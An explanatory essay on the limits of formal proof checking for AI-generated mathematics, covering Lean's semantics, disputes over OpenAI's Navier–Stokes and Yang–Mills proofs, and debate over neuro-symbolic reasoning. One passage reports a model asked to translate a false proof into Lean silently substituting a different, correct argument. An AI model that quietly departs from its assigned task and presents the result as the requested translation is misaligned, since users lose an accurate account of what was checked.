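A verifier certifies the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one its author had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that differs from the one they intended, and Lean would not report an error because the proof is valid.

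The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore verified the theorem but did not check the argument the model was asked to translate.

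Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives using up to four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five more, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the written proof and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

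Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can trust the theorem, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper still has to check each argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. People can still check a particular translation, and the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof.

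Experts can still disagree about whether a formal statement answers the intended question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. Lean cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could accept that the code is valid.

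### Questions that a checker can't settle

Most questions have no formal statement. A program can check whether closing the bridge follows from the road authority's rules, but not whether those rules are sensible. Belle and Marcus (2026) favour hybrid systems in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, but they acknowledge that almost no real application comes with a complete formal description and that many statements are hard to call simply true.

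A verifier also can't supply a good proposal. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 valid options at each one, and only one sequence works. With the same verifier, a program that chose at random would find that sequence about once in 10³⁴ attempts, while a network that picked the right option half the time would find it about once in a million.

In some systems, the network translates the question into logic instead of proposing a solution, and a symbolic solver finds the answer. If the translation is wrong, the solver can return a wrong answer that follows logically from the wrong premises. GPT-3's mistranslated question, in which a date touched a blue object, would have caused this problem.

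### Which part does the reasoning?

Belle and Marcus argue that neither the neural network nor the logical solver is enough alone, because each is strong where the other is weak. They cite AlphaProof as evidence that combining them works, and consider a separate solver "unavoidable". On their account, the combined system reasons, although neither part does alone.

Lampinen disagrees in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, where he regards symbols as external tools. In his view, a proof checker contributes no more to the network's reasoning than algebra software contributes to a mathematician's, and the proof comes mainly from the network's ability to spot patterns and promising routes.

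OpenAI's model did not use a solver at the 2025 Olympiad, which supports Lampinen against the claim that a solver is unavoidable. Belle and Marcus have a stronger case about reliability, because the withdrawn manuscripts show that a model can produce hundreds of proofs without its developer knowing which are sound. Their account also fits AlphaProof, which relies on Lean at every step of its search, better than OpenAI's more recent work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. If that describes the whole process, Lean gave people a reason to trust the result but did not help the model find it.
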